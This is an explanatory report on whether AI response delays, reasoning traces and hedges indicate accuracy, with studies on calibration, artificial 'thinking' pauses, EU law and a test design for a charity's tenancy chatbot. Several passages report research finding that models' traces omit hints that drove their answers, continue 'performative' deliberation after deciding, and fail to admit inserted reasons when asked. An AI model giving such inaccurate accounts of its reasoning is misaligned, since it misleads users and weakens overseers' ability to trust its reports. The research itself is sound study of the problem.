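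What a model does after expressing doubt also matters. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label the behaviour in 15,282 traces from 15 models. They compared accuracy with and without each behaviour, first across all questions and then among eight attempts by one small reasoning model at the same mathematics problem.

| Behaviour in the trace | Difference in accuracy, all questions (text-only models) | Difference in accuracy, same question |
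|---|---|---|
| Expresses doubt or confusion | −14 points | +1 point |
| Considers alternatives | +1 point | +5 points |
| Corrects an earlier step | +12 points | +27 points |

Expressed doubt was associated with wrong answers across different questions, but not across attempts at the same question, so it was probably a sign that the question was hard. Correcting an earlier step was associated with right answers in both comparisons. However, GPT-4o had the right answer when it labelled the traces, so it may have been more likely to label a change of mind as a correction when the change led to that answer. A word like "wait" can introduce either doubt or a correction. If the tenant sees "Wait, the lease has a termination clause", the model may be fixing a mistake, so the "wait" is not a reason for him to trust the answer less.

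Training has also made doubt more common. Nyandwi and colleagues found doubt in 25% to 85% of traces from reasoning models, depending on the test, compared with 4% to 28% from ordinary ones. Doubt doesn't require a hard question, either. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) made models hesitate over simple ones by altering their internal states.

The absence of doubt may be more informative. Pandey and colleagues built a list of hedging words for each of seven models and found that answers whose traces contained none were right 96% of the time, compared with about 80% of answers overall. About a quarter of answers had such traces. These traces were probably also shorter and about easier questions, so the lack of hedging may not fully explain the higher accuracy. The share of answers with unhedged traces ranged from 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so someone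 who learned to trust such traces on Claude would find the habit nearly useless on Gemini. For both models, the researchers could see only summaries of the traces, which may have left out some hedges.

### Whether the trace shows what drove the answer

A trace can predict errors and still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, put hints to the answer into questions and, when a model's answer followed the hint, checked whether its trace mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and gives the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint as 39% in the original and 74.8% in its own. The later hints were more explicit, the later judge accepted a wider range of wording as a mention, and the model itself may have changed in between. The rate evidently depends a good deal on how the test is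 run, but even in the later test, the traces left out the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the answer followed it.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested when models settle on an answer by stopping them after each sentence of reasoning and making them answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Stopping it early saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by 2%, so most, but not all, of the later text was unnecessary. In about two-thirds of cases, the model would have given the same answer without any reasoning, so a longer wait did not improve the answer.

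*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of nine open models with their internal states. At each step, the researchers estimated from the model's internal state how much probability it gave to the correct answer, and checked whether the written trace had reached that answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal estimate had stopped changing while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

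The method tracks the probability of the right answer, so it shows little about how a model settles on a wrong one, a gap that matters for overreliance. It also counts the model as committed once that probability passes 30%, a low threshold, although Li and colleagues got similar results with others.

Reasoning traces can affect a model's answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the reasoning of three open models. For example, when a model was asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, they inserted the thought that it should avoid Einstein, either because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name or because the model hated humans. They did this with 50 such lists and then asked the model why it had left the item out.

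| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the item with no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Listed it after a plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Listed it after an extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Admitted the plausible reason when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Admitted the extreme reason when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

So text in the trace can change an answer drastically. However, the lists had no single correct answer, and the text was inserted at the start, before the model had settled on anything, so later steps may still make little difference. The low rates of admission are also a reason for the tenant not to rely on asking the chatbot why it gave its answer, because it will write a new explanation, which may leave out what the trace shows. He would do better to open the reasoning panel, though a summary there could omit the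 same thing.

### Delays that have nothing to do with the question

A user without access to the trace has only the clock, which is a worse guide than length because other things affect it. Roughly,

time to the answer = queueing and network delay + (tokens written ÷ writing speed) + time spent on tools

Only the number of tokens, and sometimes the use of tools, depends on the question. Barazandeh and colleagues showed how much the other factors can vary by running Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor. With 8 requests at once, 79.2% of its answers arrived within 45 seconds, compared with 1.4% with 56 requests. In 45 seconds, the model could generate about 1,500 tokens with 8 requests and 600 with 56, so the same wait could mean very different amounts of reasoning. Answers on compar:IA also slowed when providers were busy.

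When a model uses tools, it can take more steps at a lower effort setting, the opposite of what a user would expect. Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model of Sol, took 21.5 steps with reasoning turned off and 5.4 at low effort, on tasks it solved at both settings. A provider can also change the default effort without users knowing, which would make every answer slower or faster at once.

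Such delays make response time a less informative sign of error. In the invented example, a user who checked only the slow answers would check 100 and find 30 of the 35 wrong ones. If a busy server added 35 seconds to 40 of the easy questions, 38 of which the model gets right, the user would have to check 140 answers to find 32 wrong ones, and 77% of the slow answers would be right instead of 70%.

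## Deciding whether cues should reflect uncertainty

People draw conclusions from how long an AI system takes to respond, even though this is a poor guide to its accuracy. Providers therefore have to decide what should determine their systems' delays, "thinking" messages and hedges. Some researchers treat timing as a design choice. Others argue that artificial delays mislead people, that cues should reflect the model's actual uncertainty, or that machines should not imitate human thinking at all.

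### Pacing as a design choice

In discussing their experiment with 2-, 9- and 20-second waits, Tan and colleagues argue that developers should treat the wait as a setting to adjust, not just a delay to reduce. A system could estimate what kind of task the user has and pace its reply to suit, or let users set the pace themselves.

The best argument for adding delays is that any response speed can affect how people judge an answer. If people find a two-second answer shallow, a provider that replies as fast as it can is also influencing their judgment. Felicia Tan, who led the experiment, told WSN, New York University's student newspaper, that it is "not good" when responses come so fast that people don't read them. Pauses can also make a chatbot more pleasant to talk to. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) found that when a chatbot adapted its pacing to the conversation, people talking about their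 careers thought it listened better and felt more affective trust in it.

Tan's experiment gives little support for longer pauses on weighty questions. The effect of the wait on ratings did not differ reliably between writing tasks and advice tasks. About 14% of the people who noticed a delay said waiting was fine if the answer was good, but only about 6% said so after waiting 20 seconds on advice tasks.

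A question can also be serious without being difficult. Someone with crushing chest pain who asks whether to call an ambulance needs an immediate yes. Tan and colleagues themselves warn that even small artificial waits could be risky in healthcare, finance and safety. A pause triggered by the subject shows only that the system recognised a serious topic, but users could easily take it as a sign of careful work.

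### Benevolent deception

Tan also told WSN that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Tan and colleagues call this "performative deliberation", meaning hesitation, slow pacing or a staged release of the answer that simulates mental effort. They credit the idea to *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a study of dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make.

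Shi and colleagues list eleven kinds of dark pattern, none specifically about timing. The nearest is "opaque reasoning processes", where a confident, coherent answer hides flawed or invented reasoning. But their definition of a dark pattern depends on the effect on the user, not the developer's intent, so it would cover a fake pause that changed what someone believed. The 34 people they interviewed, all under 30, often missed tactics that resembled ordinary chatbot behavior, especially when they doubted their own judgment. A fake pause should be even harder to spot, because users can't see when the model finished.

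Designers have argued about such tricks for a long time. The industrial designer Dieter Rams included "Good design is honest" among his principles. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan (Desney Tan, a different researcher) and Teevan (2013) asked whether that is always right. They define benevolent deception as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer, and they think designers should study it instead of treating it as taboo.

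Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes some of the examples that Adar has collected:

- Some rehabilitation robots under-report how hard a patient is pushing, so that the patient gets past a learned sense of weakness.
- When early electronic telephone exchanges misdialled, they let the call go through to the wrong number. Most callers assumed that they had made the mistake and redialled.
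- Coin-counting machines are rumoured to take longer than they need, because customers distrust a very quick count.

Different people benefit in each case. The patient recovers faster, whereas the telephone company kept its reputation for never failing while the caller took the blame. If the rumour about the coin machine is true, its delay does little harm, because it reassures people about a count that is nearly always right. A chatbot is wrong much more often, and when it is, a reassuring delay hides the error, much as the telephone exchange hid its faults.

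Adar and colleagues analyse such cases with a model from criminology based on motive, means and opportunity. Tan and colleagues apply it to delays. The motive may be to help users reflect, the means is the timing users see, and the opportunity exists because they can't check how long the model actually took. Tan and colleagues add that the ethics depend partly on whether a truthful alternative is available.

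A chatbot can usually give people time to think without misleading them. It could show the tenant a message saying that his answer is ready and suggesting that he find the termination clause in his lease before reading it. If the pause helps by giving him time to think, it will still help when he knows it is deliberate. A benefit that disappears once he knows must have come from the false belief that the model was busy. The rehabilitation robot may be an exception, because the patient's progress could depend on not knowing the truth.

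People also tend to resent being deceived by someone who is guessing what is good for them. In *Paternalistic lies* (2018), seven studies with 2,260 people found that participants appreciated lies that unequivocally benefited them but penalised lies that rested on assumptions about their interests. They thought such liars lacked good intentions, violated their autonomy and misjudged what they wanted. A designer who adds seven seconds to every reply makes that kind of guess about every user, including those in a hurry. Tan and colleagues conclude that delays from real computation need little justification, but that providers who shape timing to influence users should tell them or give them control.

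### Why a free delay carries no information

Even a user who doesn't mind a little deception learns nothing from an artificial delay. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are right, and let *a*_R and *a*_W be the shares of right and wrong answers that come with a delay. Then

share of delayed answers that are right = *p* × *a*_R ÷ (*p* × *a*_R + (1 − *p*) × *a*_W)

If the provider delays every answer, or chooses which ones to delay at random, *a*_R equals *a*_W and the formula reduces to *p*. With a model that is right 80% of the time, a delayed answer is then right 80% of the time, which the user could have assumed without waiting. If instead the delay fell on 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the user could learn something useful from it, because only 40% of delayed answers would be right, compared with 90% of the others.

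Users have no reason to assume that a delay reflects a model's uncertainty, because a provider can add one with a simple timer. If people reward slow answers, the maker of a weak model has at least as much reason to add a delay as the maker of a strong one. Once both do, slowness no longer distinguishes the models. Economists call an action that reveals hidden quality a signal. A signal works best when it costs more for those whose quality is poor. For example, a long warranty is a good signal of a reliable car because the maker of an unreliable car would have to spend much more on repairs.

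A long, genuine reasoning trace shows that the provider paid for computing time, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Wrong answers usually cost as much to produce as right ones, and often more, because traces tend to be longer when the answer is wrong.

A provider could offer something closer to one. Suppose it may label an answer "reliable", gains an amount *b* from the added custom each time it does so, and must pay the user *L* whenever a labelled answer is wrong. If it thinks that an answer has a chance *q* of being right, the label pays only when

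*b* > (1 − *q*) × *L*, or equivalently *q* > 1 − *b* ÷ *L*

If the provider gained 10 cents from each label and paid one dollar whenever a labeled answer was wrong, it would label only answers it thought more than 90% likely to be right. The label would then be informative even if the provider cared only about profit. However, someone would have to establish which answers were wrong, which is easy for arithmetic but slow for tenancy law.

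Software can also tie a cue to the facts by setting it from a measured estimate of the model's confidence, and an outside auditor can check that it does. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, also see an advantage in trustworthiness cues that are relatively expensive to obtain.

### Cues that follow the model's doubt

Liao and Sundar argue that a cue should truthfully communicate how trustworthy the model is and should be likely to lead its intended users to well-calibrated judgments. Both requirements support linking cues to real uncertainty, because people will read something into the delivery whether or not it is informative.

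The provider's estimate of uncertainty may be poor. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, a wrong answer received a higher confidence score than a right one about a quarter of the time. A cue based on such scores is still much better than one unrelated to the answer. But users who learned to trust it would be less prepared for its failures than users who had learned to ignore it, which is a reason to measure the cue and publish its error rate.

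The second requirement is harder to meet, because users may take an honest cue to mean the opposite of what it does. If a provider delayed each answer in proportion to the model's doubt, a tenant who takes slowness as a sign of care would be most confident in the answers the model was least sure of. Users are less likely to misread "I'm not sure" in this way, so it is probably better to express doubt in words than through timing.

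In Kim's medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges made better decisions but were less keen to use the system. A company whose system hedges when it should may therefore lose customers to one whose system doesn't, unless buyers can see which system's users make fewer mistakes.

### Removing the human touches

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) want researchers to stop describing the intermediate text a model produces before its answer as "reasoning" or "thinking". Training typically rewards a correct final answer regardless of the steps before it, so they see little reason to expect those steps to be valid. Phrases like "aha" or "wait a minute" make a reader imagine a person having an insight, but they are not evidence that anything similar happened in the model.

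Part of their evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, each model wrote out a log in the style of A*, a standard search algorithm. When the researchers trained models on logs from different mazes, the models found paths at least as accurately as those trained on the correct logs. Another model, trained on complicated mazes, often wrote extremely long logs for a maze with no walls and then failed to solve it, although A* would solve it almost at once. These models were specialised, so the results may not carry over fully to a commercial chatbot, but they do show that a log can improve a model's answers without describing the problem correctly.

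Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that deliberately making the text a model produces before its answer more human-like is dangerous, and that trust should come from the user or an independent verifier checking the solution itself. They also think that making this text readable can make answers less accurate. By their account, DeepSeek's model originally mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and its answers got worse after the company retrained it to write in readable English.

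Their proposal works best where a verifier exists, as it does for a maze or a piece of code. No program can certify the answer the tenant gets about his lease. Telling him plainly how likely that answer is to be wrong would partly make up for this, although Kambhampati and colleagues don't call for it.

Their evidence that traces harm users is weaker than their evidence about what traces are. They cite an experiment by Palod and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with theirs, as showing that traces make people accept more wrong answers. But traces barely raised acceptance of wrong answers in that experiment. A trace can also be useful even if it doesn't record how the model computed its answer, because a contradiction in the trace is still a reason to check the answer.

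A designer cannot remove every cue. A blank screen still makes users wait if it lasts twenty seconds, and a long answer still looks like more work than a short one. But a designer can remove humanlike cues and keep some useful messages. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their criticism because these have a meaning outside the model. Their view therefore allows a notice that a web search has started, but not a chatbot that says "hmm".

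### True words and false impressions

These disagreements are easier to follow if we ask separately whether a cue is literally true, whether it leaves a true impression, and whether it improves people's decisions.

The invented chatbot's 40-second answers benefited from the extra time but were still six times as likely to be wrong as its 5-second answers. Suppose it displays "Thought for 40 seconds" after a hard question. The message is true, but a user who takes it as proof that the answer is accurate forms a false belief and makes a worse decision.

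The standards can also come apart in other ways.

| Cue | Literally true? | True impression? | Better decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thought for 40 seconds" after real work | Yes | No, if users take it as proof of accuracy | No, they accept more wrong answers |
| An artificial pause that users spend thinking | It states nothing | No, the machine seems to need the time | Yes, in Park's visual tasks |
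| "I'm not sure", placed at random | Only by luck | Partly, since the system was often wrong | Yes, in Kim's medical experiment |
| An accurate "70% likely" that users can't act on | Yes | Yes | No |

Defenders of benevolent deception care most about the last column, and critics of artificial delay care most about the middle one. Meeting only the first standard achieves very little, since a provider can still choose true statements because they leave a false impression. Whether that counts as deception depends partly on what the provider expects users to conclude. A company that added a timer out of habit made a mistake, but it is misleading users if it has tested the timer, found that they take it as proof of accuracy, and kept it for that reason.

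### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee those systems to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output, to interpret it correctly, and to disregard it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments.

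Even then, Article 14 will protect the tenant only indirectly, if at all. It concerns people whose job is to oversee a high-risk system, such as staff reviewing its recommendations, not ordinary chatbot users. Awareness is also a modest goal, since explaining automation errors to Skitka's students reduced only one of the two kinds. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An overseer who knows about automation bias could therefore still have to use a screen that encourages it.

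Article 5 of the Act, which bans certain manipulative systems, has applied since February 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and causes harm or is reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the distortion must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page describes the harms as significant and includes harm to financial interests.

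A fake pause could count as a deceptive technique, but it would rarely meet the other conditions. The waits in Tan's experiment, for example, had no reliable effect on what people did. A provider would be at greater risk if it faked deliberation to sell people a ruinous investment.

Consumer law has a lower threshold, and Shi and colleagues note that manipulative interfaces may breach it. Under the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice can be misleading because of its overall presentation even if the information is correct, provided it is likely to lead the average consumer to a transaction they would not otherwise have made. This comes close to the standard of leaving a true impression. It would apply most clearly to a company that charged extra for "deep thinking" and delivered the ordinary answer after a delay. It fits the tenant's case less well, because his costly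 decision is about his rent, not about buying the chatbot.

### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish standards for their models' behavior that are higher than the law requires. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implication.

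OpenAI's Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. To do well on this ranking, a model has to hedge its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so hedging everything or nothing won't work. Hedges also have to follow this pattern to help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

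Both documents are mainly about what the model writes and does. A product team usually designs the timer, the pulsing dot and the speed of the text, and the model may have no information about them. Claude could write "probably" exactly where it should while an app built on it delayed the reply by nine seconds to make it look considered. The tenant would then overestimate how much work went into his answer, even though Claude had followed its constitution.

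## Building and testing a cue tied to uncertainty

Suppose a housing charity runs the tenant's chatbot and wants it to show doubt mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. The charity first needs to estimate each answer's chance of being right. It then has to check that estimate, choose how to show it, and test whether it helps tenants make better decisions.

### Choosing an estimate

Developers can ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, which takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model. They can also use the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. These require almost no extra computation, but most leading providers don't release them, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, which used much older models, such probabilities had an AUC (the chance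 that a right answer scores above a wrong one) of 0.75 to 0.78.

A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers agree. With a reasoning model, each repeat means paying for another full reasoning trace. The method also needs software that can detect whether two answers match, which is easy for multiple-choice letters and harder for paragraphs.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence, agreement and a simple average of the two on 17 sets of questions, using three mid-sized open models. The table gives the AUC of each, with law shown both separately and within the humanities.

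| | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Agreement among eight answers | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Both, two answers | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Both, eight answers | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

On average, combining the two signals from two answers worked better than using either signal alone with eight. Law was the exception, and also the subject where stated confidence did worst, only a little better than guessing. A larger model might do better, but the charity shouldn't assume that a method that works on mathematics will also work on questions about leases.

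Developers can also train a separate predictor that uses a model's internal features. The one in *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.88 on mathematics. The stated confidence of four small commercial models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored between 0.56 and 0.69. But the predictor was trained on mathematics problems, and a charity that rents a commercial model can't access that model's internal features.

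Zhang, Zhu and colleagues propose using the model's track record instead. Their software stores past questions with the model's stated confidence, the grade, and a short lesson the model wrote after seeing the grade. For a new answer, it finds the 50 stored cases most similar in subject and stated confidence and calculates what share were right. The model then reads those cases and restates its confidence, and the software averages the two figures. This method matched or beat measuring agreement among ten answers in 23 of 24 comparisons, at about a tenth of the cost of generating those answers. With Gemini 3.5 Flash on one hard exam, its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for either stated confidence or agreement.

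The grades have to come from outside the model. When models graded their own past answers, they marked their confident mistakes as right, which made the record worse than one with no grades. If a charity's advisers already correct the chatbot's mistakes, those corrections would be a good source of grades.

### Checking it on the charity's own questions

An estimate can fail because its percentages don match how often the answers are right, or because they don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on models' self-assessment, call the first a problem of calibration and the second a problem of sensitivity.

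Suppose the charity's advisers grade 100 answers and sort them into three bands by the model's stated confidence.

| Band | Answers | Average stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 98% | 57 | 3 | 95% |
| Medium | 25 | 85% | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Low | 15 | 60% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share right, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

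0.60 × 3 + 0.25 × 13 + 0.15 × 27 = about 9 percentage points

To find the AUC, pair each of the 80 right answers with each of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 1,600 pairs. The right answer is in a higher band in 1,149 of them, and the two share a band in 347. Counting ties as half,

AUC = (1,149 + 173.5) ÷ 1,600 = 0.83

The charity can fix the calibration by relabelling the bands 95%, 72% and 33%. This reduces the calibration error on these answers to almost zero and leaves the AUC at 0.83. Relabelling can't fix poor sensitivity, however. A model that gives 80% for every answer and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUC of 0.5, so its confidence can't be the basis for a useful cue.

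Some recent models report confidence that comes close to matching their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about a set of financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol put its confidence at 90 or more on all 123 answers, averaging 98.5, but was right 83% of the time. Fable 5 used a wider range, and in its top confidence band it averaged 94.5 and was right 95% of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, that band's accuracy fell to 89% while its average confidence hardly changed, so calibration on tidy test questions may not hold in real use.

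More capable models aren't always better calibrated. On the proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 12 points, while Gemini 3, the second-best performer, had an error of 27 points.

Another common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses on four-choice questions and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average. In ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues' *ConfidenceBench* (2026), five of 15 models scored worse than this. The paper reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.103 tied with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper names as best calibrated.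 The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

The grading also needs care. Sánchez's marking software rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Before any correction, 72% of the six models' answers marked wrong had a confidence of 80 or more. With provisional corrections, that share fell to about half.

One hundred answers are also too few. Only 15 fall in the low band, so the 33% has a margin of error of about 24 points either way. The margin would fall to about 9 points with 100 answers in that band. The charity should therefore grade several hundred real questions from tenants.

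### Choosing the form

A cue could be a number, a phrase, a highlight or a flag. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test of a numerical cue with 72 people. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and an AI's. Some saw the AI's confidence, given as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people, and this confidence was well calibrated.

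People who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%. People who didn't see the scores relied on it about equally at every confidence level. So the scores made trust follow the AI's accuracy more closely, but they didn't improve the final decisions.

The likely reason is that people had nothing better to rely on. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI even where it was least confident. Where it was confident, they seldom disagreed with it anyway. A warning helps only if the user has a better option than accepting the answer, so the charity's cue should include one, such as an adviser's phone number or a link to the relevant law.

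Later results are mixed. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), showing the AI's uncertainty made people slightly more accurate than showing its prediction alone, though the result was barely statistically significant. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), none of the ways of presenting uncertainty reduced overreliance.

A flag on only the least certain answers would be simpler than a score on every answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a yellow flag for this, meant for decision-makers who have learned what it means. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' results on four sets of reasoning questions, flagging the least confident fifth of answers would have marked 50% of all the errors. Choosing that fifth by stated confidence alone would have marked 45%, so the simpler method was nearly as good for this purpose.

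Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a flag appears on 20 answers, including half of the wrong ones. Then 10 of the 20 flagged answers are wrong, as are 10 of the 80 unflagged ones. The charity could truthfully write "answers like this are wrong about half the time" beside a flag, but it should also explain that one in eight unflagged answers is wrong.

### Tying time to confidence

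No published experiment appears to have made a chatbot's delay before answering depend on its confidence in the answer. The closest is *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which varied how long people had to consider an AI's prediction after seeing it.

The researchers first showed that more time can help people reject wrong AI predictions. Forty-seven people predicted whether students would pass a course while seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers had reversed some of the AI's correct predictions to make them wrong. People rejected 48% of these when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

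In a second experiment with 479 people, one group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group had the same timing and also saw the label "low" or "high".

| | Right when the AI was wrong and unsure | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Same time for every case | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
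| Time tied to confidence | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| Time tied to confidence, with the label | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Timing alone made almost no difference. When the AI was wrong and uncertain, people did better if they also saw the label, but still much worse than people who had no AI. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right only about 60% of the time in the test. The inflated figure probably made people more likely to accept its wrong predictions. No group saw the label without the extra time, so the label alone may have caused the improvement.

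Rastogi and colleagues also suspect that the unexplained timing made participants trust the AI less in general, because they agreed with it less often even when it was confident. A chatbot that paused without explanation before uncertain answers might have the same effect, and users might also mistake the pause for a sign of careful thought.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the timing of a 10-second pause depended on how much the user trusted the AI. When trust was above 8 out of 10, the pause came after the AI's recommendation, which gave users time to think about it before deciding. They relied on the AI more appropriately and made better decisions. When trust was below 5, the software displayed "AI is thinking..." during a pause before the recommendation. This did not reduce how often users rejected good advice.

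Hesitation in speech may be easier to interpret. The review *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes a question-answering system whose delays and fillers made listeners think it was less certain. *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021) proposes that a voice assistant's delivery should match its confidence, because people took longer to notice Alexa's mistakes when it sounded sure. This is still a proposal, and for now there is more evidence for written labels than for pauses.

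### Making users think first

The charity could instead try to make tenants think harder about every answer. One method is cognitive forcing, which adds a step, such as a delay or a request for the user's own answer, that makes it harder to accept advice automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. It mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, and they may need the help least.

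*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three measures on 400 people. Participants answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer that they should verify the advice, some saw highlights on words the model was uncertain about, and some got guidance but had to work out the answer themselves.

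These measures reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people reject good advice. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people think worse of the system. People took much longer to use the guidance that gave no direct answer. Only the disclaimer helped people rely on the advice more appropriately, and only on the reasoning questions. The disclaimer still worked better than the word "Verify" did in Skitka's flight simulator, perhaps because these participants had already worked on the question. Each person saw only two questions of each kind, so the results may depend on the questions chosen.

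Asking for the user's answer first can also make good advice less effective. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who answered first were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's prediction, although the AI was right about 76% of the time. The more confident they had been, the less often they adopted a conflicting prediction. In the hiring experiment described earlier, visible reasoning increased agreement with the AI even when people decided first.

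Whether people see the AI's answer before or after making their own decision may matter most when they are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure were faster but overrelied more if they saw the AI's answer first. Without time pressure, the order made no detectable difference.

The charity could combine the two approaches by adding a step only where the estimate is low. Tenants would get answers to routine questions immediately, but before answering a doubtful one, the system would ask them to find the termination clause in their lease. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) describes a similar design, which requires an extra click to see the model's answer on topics where the user did better than the model in a short quiz.

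### Running the test

The charity should assign people at random to at least four groups:

- no cue
- a flag on the answers with the lowest estimates
- the same flag on the same number of answers, chosen at random
- a request to think first, on every answer

The third group, which sees the random flag, is essential because hedges placed at random made people more accurate in Kim's medical experiment, presumably by making them check more. If the flag based on the estimate does no better than the random one, the estimate isn't helping. Only the fourth group should answer before seeing the chatbot's answer, because asking every group to do so would make them all think first.

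Every participant should see the same stored answers, some right and some wrong, flagged using the system's actual uncertainty estimate. Some wrong answers will then have no flag, as in real use. Twenty questions at 80% accuracy give each person four wrong answers. Eight questions with four wrong answers would be quicker but might make people unusually suspicious. The charity should record which answers people accept, how long they take, and whether they open a source, search the web or look at the lease. It can also ask for trust ratings but shouldn't use them to decide the outcome of the test.

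The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. The earlier estimate of 800 judgments of wrong answers per group, for a fall in acceptance from 54% to 47%, gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. It comes from this formula, where *n* is the number of judgments:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.54 × 0.46 + 0.47 × 0.53] ÷ (0.54 − 0.47)² = about 800

If each person judges four wrong answers and every judgment is independent, each group needs 200 people. If each person's judgments tend to go the same way, *n* grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of wrong answers each person judges and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.6 and each group needs about 320 people. The 0.2 is a guess, but Biswas and Lin found that in real conversations, about a fifth of the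 variation in whether users questioned an answer came from differences between conversations.

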